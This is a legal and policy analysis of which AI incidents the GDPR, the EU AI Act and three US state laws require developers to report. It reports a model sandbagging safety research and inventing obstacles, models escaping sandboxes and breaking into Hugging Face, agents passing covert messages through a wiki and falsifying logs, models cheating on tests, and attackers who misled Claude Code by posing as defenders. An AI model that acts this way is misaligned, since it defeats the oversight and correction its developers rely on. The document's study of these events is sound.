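The GDPR gives government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, no right to see a developer's record of breaches. These institutes test AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The record would help them judge, for example, whether the developer can protect a model's weights from theft.

The DPC may be able to share a notification voluntarily. Section 26 allows its staff to disclose confidential information to a public authority, "whether in the State or otherwise", if this helps the two cooperate in their respective functions. An institute that was legally a public authority could therefore ask for a developer's notifications, even from outside Ireland. It would have to persuade the DPC that the exchange served data protection as well as AI safety, and that EU secrecy rules allowed it. The DPC could refuse,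 and no institute is known to have used this route. A private testing organisation would not qualify as a public authority, so it would need the DPC's authorisation or another legal basis.

An institute could ask the DPC for statistics instead, such as how many notifications came from AI developers and how many reported breaches caused by software faults. These would reveal less about any one company, although a very small total might still identify it. The DPC would first have to sort its notifications into these categories, which its published figures do not use.

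The developer could provide much more. The GDPR doesn't prevent a company from showing an institute its notifications and breach register, provided it removes or protects the personal data in them. The register should include the causes of breaches and the minor incidents that no regulator has heard about. An institute could request these records before agreeing to test a model, but it would have to trust that the company had handed over everything, because only the DPC could check the register against the company's systems.

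## Which AI incidents lie outside privacy law, and do other laws catch them?

The GDPR does not require a developer even to record an incident in a breach register unless the incident has a link to the EU, involves a security failure and actually affects personal data. Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 lacked at least one of these elements. The EU and three American states have passed laws that make developers report some AI incidents whether or not personal data leaked, but most of these duties begin only after severe harm.

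### Dangerous behaviour without personal data

A model can mislead its developer without exposing anyone's data. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16 per cent in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. It also reported that its monitors mostly missed this behaviour. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to The Wall Street Journal had shown more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Neither case involved any known leak, change or loss of personal data, so OpenAI had nothing to report under the GDPR.

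The same is true when a developer discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an early-stage test of Anthropic's Mythos model in which a researcher asked it to escape from a closed-off system and send a message. The model did so, and then found a way to reach the wider internet without being asked.

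Safeguards can also fail without affecting personal data. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after it escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment) and posted to GitHub. This was a security failure, but there is no sign that the post contained personal data.

### Harm without a security failure

A chatbot's advice can injure someone without breaching the security of their data. ChatGPT's advice may have poisoned a 60-year-old man described in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). He wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not see his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included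 bromide and gave no specific health warning.

Customers can also misuse a model without breaking into the developer's systems. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The attackers got the model to help by claiming to be doing defensive security tests. Any organisation that lost personal data may have had to notify a regulator, but Anthropic had suffered no breach itself and published its account voluntarily.

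### The intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum

Some breaches of personal data have no link to the EU. For example, the GDPR did not protect the South Koreans affected by the ChatGPT breach of March 2023, though South Korea's privacy law did. OpenAI appears to have had no duty to report an earlier intrusion.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, fifteen months after the staff meeting, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024).

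According to Metz, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security.

Under the GDPR, the incident would have fit the definition of a breach even though it involved no customer data. The regulation also protects employees' data, and a forum post with its author's name on it is personal data. A security failure let an outsider read such posts without authorization.

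The GDPR probably did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum, because the forum lacked a sufficient link to the EU. OpenAI had no EU establishment, so the GDPR applied only where it offered services to people in the EU or monitored them, and a forum for staff in San Francisco involved neither. If the GDPR had applied, OpenAI would have had to assess the risk to its employees, and it could have argued that names beside technical discussions put nobody at risk. If that argument held, OpenAI would have had to record the intrusion in its own breach register but not report it to a regulator.

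A breach notification would have described whose names the hacker saw, but the public concern was about what the hacker learned of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI believed that the hacker had no foreign ties, but no government agency could check this without knowing about the intrusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the intrusion that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

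### Near misses

The GDPR doesn't require companies to report warning signs if nobody's data has been harmed. OpenAI had such signs before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in OpenAI's tests had used Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, as an improvised message board. They later used a previously unknown flaw in the same tool to reach the internet. OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

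Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If OpenAI had reported this to an authority then, someone might have asked whether the test environment was secure. But the report would have helped only if the authority had understood what a message board between agents could lead to, which OpenAI's own staff apparently had not.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

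The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Article 55 covers companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These companies must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities.

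Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not apply to reports under Article 55.

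The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. DLA Piper (2025) lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. The definition covers some harm that the GDPR does not. If the man who ate bromide had lived in the EU and fallen ill after the duty took effect, OpenAI might have had to report his case, provided it learned of the case and could connect it to ChatGPT.

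The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, these are five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole Code.

The best-documented report so far, described in The Next Web, concerns OpenAI's agents, which took over a dormant German-language wiki in spring 2026. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly, and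 without the filing date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported without undue delay.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki. The agents stole nothing and caused no harm that anyone has measured, so neither of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI may have reported out of caution, as it did when it wrote to ChatGPT users in March 2023.

Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face breach to be reported. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach therefore probably fell outside the duty to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the opposite view but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions,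 but MLex (2026) reports that it is uncertain how this exception applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test.

Herbosch's conclusion fits the purpose of the exemption better, since an attack on another company's live systems is no longer a contained experiment. But OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an unreleased internal model, and Article 55 applies only to models on the market. Whether Article 55 applied may therefore depend on whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, was available in the EU by then. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office anyway.

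The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that in serious cases the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The unit with these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

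### The American state laws

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California followed with SB 53, in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report if:

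- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without authority, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage in one incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

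The laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. California's penalty of up to $1 million applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer of a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under the act for failing to do so.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services. New York gives them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Reports there will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but developers must tell both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death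 or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois duty starts. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to say the core duties, including incident reports, start in January 2028.

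A report in California can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them through records requests.

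No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report in California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual summary of incidents. The summary will be anonymised, but it should show whether the office has received any reports.

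### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so only the category for deceptive models could apply.

The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit that deception. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading follows the text more closely than KQED's on this point.

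They were less sure in July that the models had deceived anyone, because no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. A month later, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Snow gave the state's view on 10 August, before that report came out.

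This makes deception easier to show, but the law also requires materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is the hardest to meet because the breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries. AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* also concludes that none of the three state laws would have required a report.

The public therefore knows about the breach largely from what OpenAI chose to reveal. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

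### The laws side by side

The table compares the AI laws with the GDPR. The penalty listed for Illinois comes from Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits for Frontier AI*, a news summary written before the governor signed the bill.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy | Maximum penalty | Known reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal-data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Supervisory authority | Professional secrecy | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Many thousands a year, including OpenAI's in March 2023 |
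| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; under the Code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for other serious harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Confidential under Article 78 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | OpenAI's on the German wiki; OpenAI also told the AI Office about Hugging Face |
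| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Confidential under Article 78 | Set by each member state | None known |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation | None known |
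| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Appears to restrict sharing of internal risk assessments | $3 million per violation | Not yet in force |

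### Three incidents under these laws

Suppose a developer has three incidents. A faulty cache shows users' conversations to strangers, an intruder copies a model's weights, and an unreleased model deceives the staff who test it but affects no one outside the company.

| | Leaked chats | Stolen weights | Deceived testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Report, unless a risk is unlikely | Disputed | No report |
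| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Possibly | Report within five days if the developer has signed the Code; otherwise uncertain | Probably no report |
| The three state laws | No report | Report only if death or bodily injury results | Report only if all the conditions on deception apply |

The leaked chats are a routine case under the GDPR. They could also be a serious incident under the AI Act, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the Act's definition includes infringements of duties that protect such rights. But the developer could argue that even a good security system can suffer a breach, so the leak alone does not prove an infringement. It could also argue that the malfunction was in the cache rather than the AI. The American states' AI laws would require nothing unless the leak contributed to a catastrophe.

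The GDPR duty to report the theft of the weights depends on whether they contain personal data. The Code of Practice applies whatever the weights contain, because copying them from a company's servers is a cybersecurity breach. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that the theft has not yet caused any of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

The American rule is difficult to apply to such a theft because the developer must report it only if it results in death or injury, and the developer cannot see what the intruder does with the copy. If someone used the model a year later to help make a poison, the developer might never learn of the connection. By then a report could no longer help the authorities recover the weights or warn likely targets. SB 53 also has a wider definition that includes theft leading to property damage, but it applies only to the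 law's whistleblower rules.

The case of the deceptive model is the least likely to be reported to an authority. It affected no personal data and did not cause the kind of harm that the AI Act requires for a report, and the research exemption may also apply. The state laws mention deception, but they exclude tests designed to elicit it, which is how developers usually look for it. Even deception found outside such tests may not have to be reported. OpenAI staff first noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles in their own research, outside any test for deception. It is debatable whether poor work on safety research "subverts controls" or materially increases catastrophic risk, and the company would make the first decision.

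California and New York have another channel that might reveal such a model. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, whether or not an incident has happened. But a summary may leave out individual failures, and the Californian office must allow access only to staff who need the information.

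The state laws would probably still not require the 2023 forum intrusion to be reported to any authority, because the hacker took no weights and nobody was injured. The AI Act would cover it only if the theft of technical discussions counted as a serious incident. The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach would also have remained known only within OpenAI.

### The case for wider duties

Arnold and Llerena argue that the existing laws require reports of events that governments would hear about anyway, such as an accident that kills 50 people. Less visible failures are more useful to report because they come early enough for someone to act. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report thefts of models and losses of control even if no harm follows, along with unexpected behaviour, new abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety measures.

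They also object that the laws require a developer to know, before it reports an incident, whether a model deceived it or showed an increased risk of catastrophe. This may become clear only after an investigation. The Hugging Face breach supports the objection, since evidence of falsified logs emerged weeks after the state had decided that the incident did not qualify.

Requiring reports of more incidents would achieve little if the reports stayed as short as California's form allows. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first account did not answer, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how the company detected the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before (OpenAI later acknowledged that it had). Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to demand such details and share them with people who can use them, including allied governments and companies with the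 same software flaw.

Governments and OpenAI support the idea. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that state officials recommended wider incident reporting in November, along with the power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

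### The objections

California's Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A broad duty could make important reports harder to find among trivial ones. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a rule that covered every attempt could produce reports every day. The Irish DPC already considers more than half of the data breaches reported to it to pose little or no risk, and the EU's unit for powerful AI models is small.

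But very few companies develop frontier models, and an authority could ask them to combine minor events in a periodic summary. Arnold and Llerena propose such summaries, with rapid reports only for the most severe incidents. This would also reduce the burden on developers. A team still trying to contain a model could send a brief notice and give the details later.

Reports can also create security risks. A detailed account of how a model escaped may describe a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed, and a government database of such accounts would attract spies and criminals. California's legislators cited these risks as a reason to keep reports from the public. They are a good reason to restrict access and delay publication, but a weaker reason to withhold reports from every authority.

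A duty to report could also discourage developers from looking for problems, because a company that has to report whatever its tests reveal can avoid reports by testing less. Arnold and Llerena would therefore combine reporting with minimum requirements for risk assessments, and allow companies to submit some findings anonymously. Minimum requirements would raise costs, and an authority would need experts to judge whether the tests were adequate.

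Vague triggers are harder to avoid. Companies already complain about the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and Arnold and Llerena's own proposal, to require whatever is most likely to change the understanding of risk, would leave developers even more to interpret. Developers could more easily follow a list of concrete events, such as an unauthorised copy of a model's weights or a model reaching the internet from a closed test. They could apply it without first deciding what the model intended or how close it came to a catastrophe. But such a list would miss new kinds of failure, such as agents taking over an abandoned wiki, which few people would have thought to include. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have limited powers to revise the reporting rules as new incidents occur.
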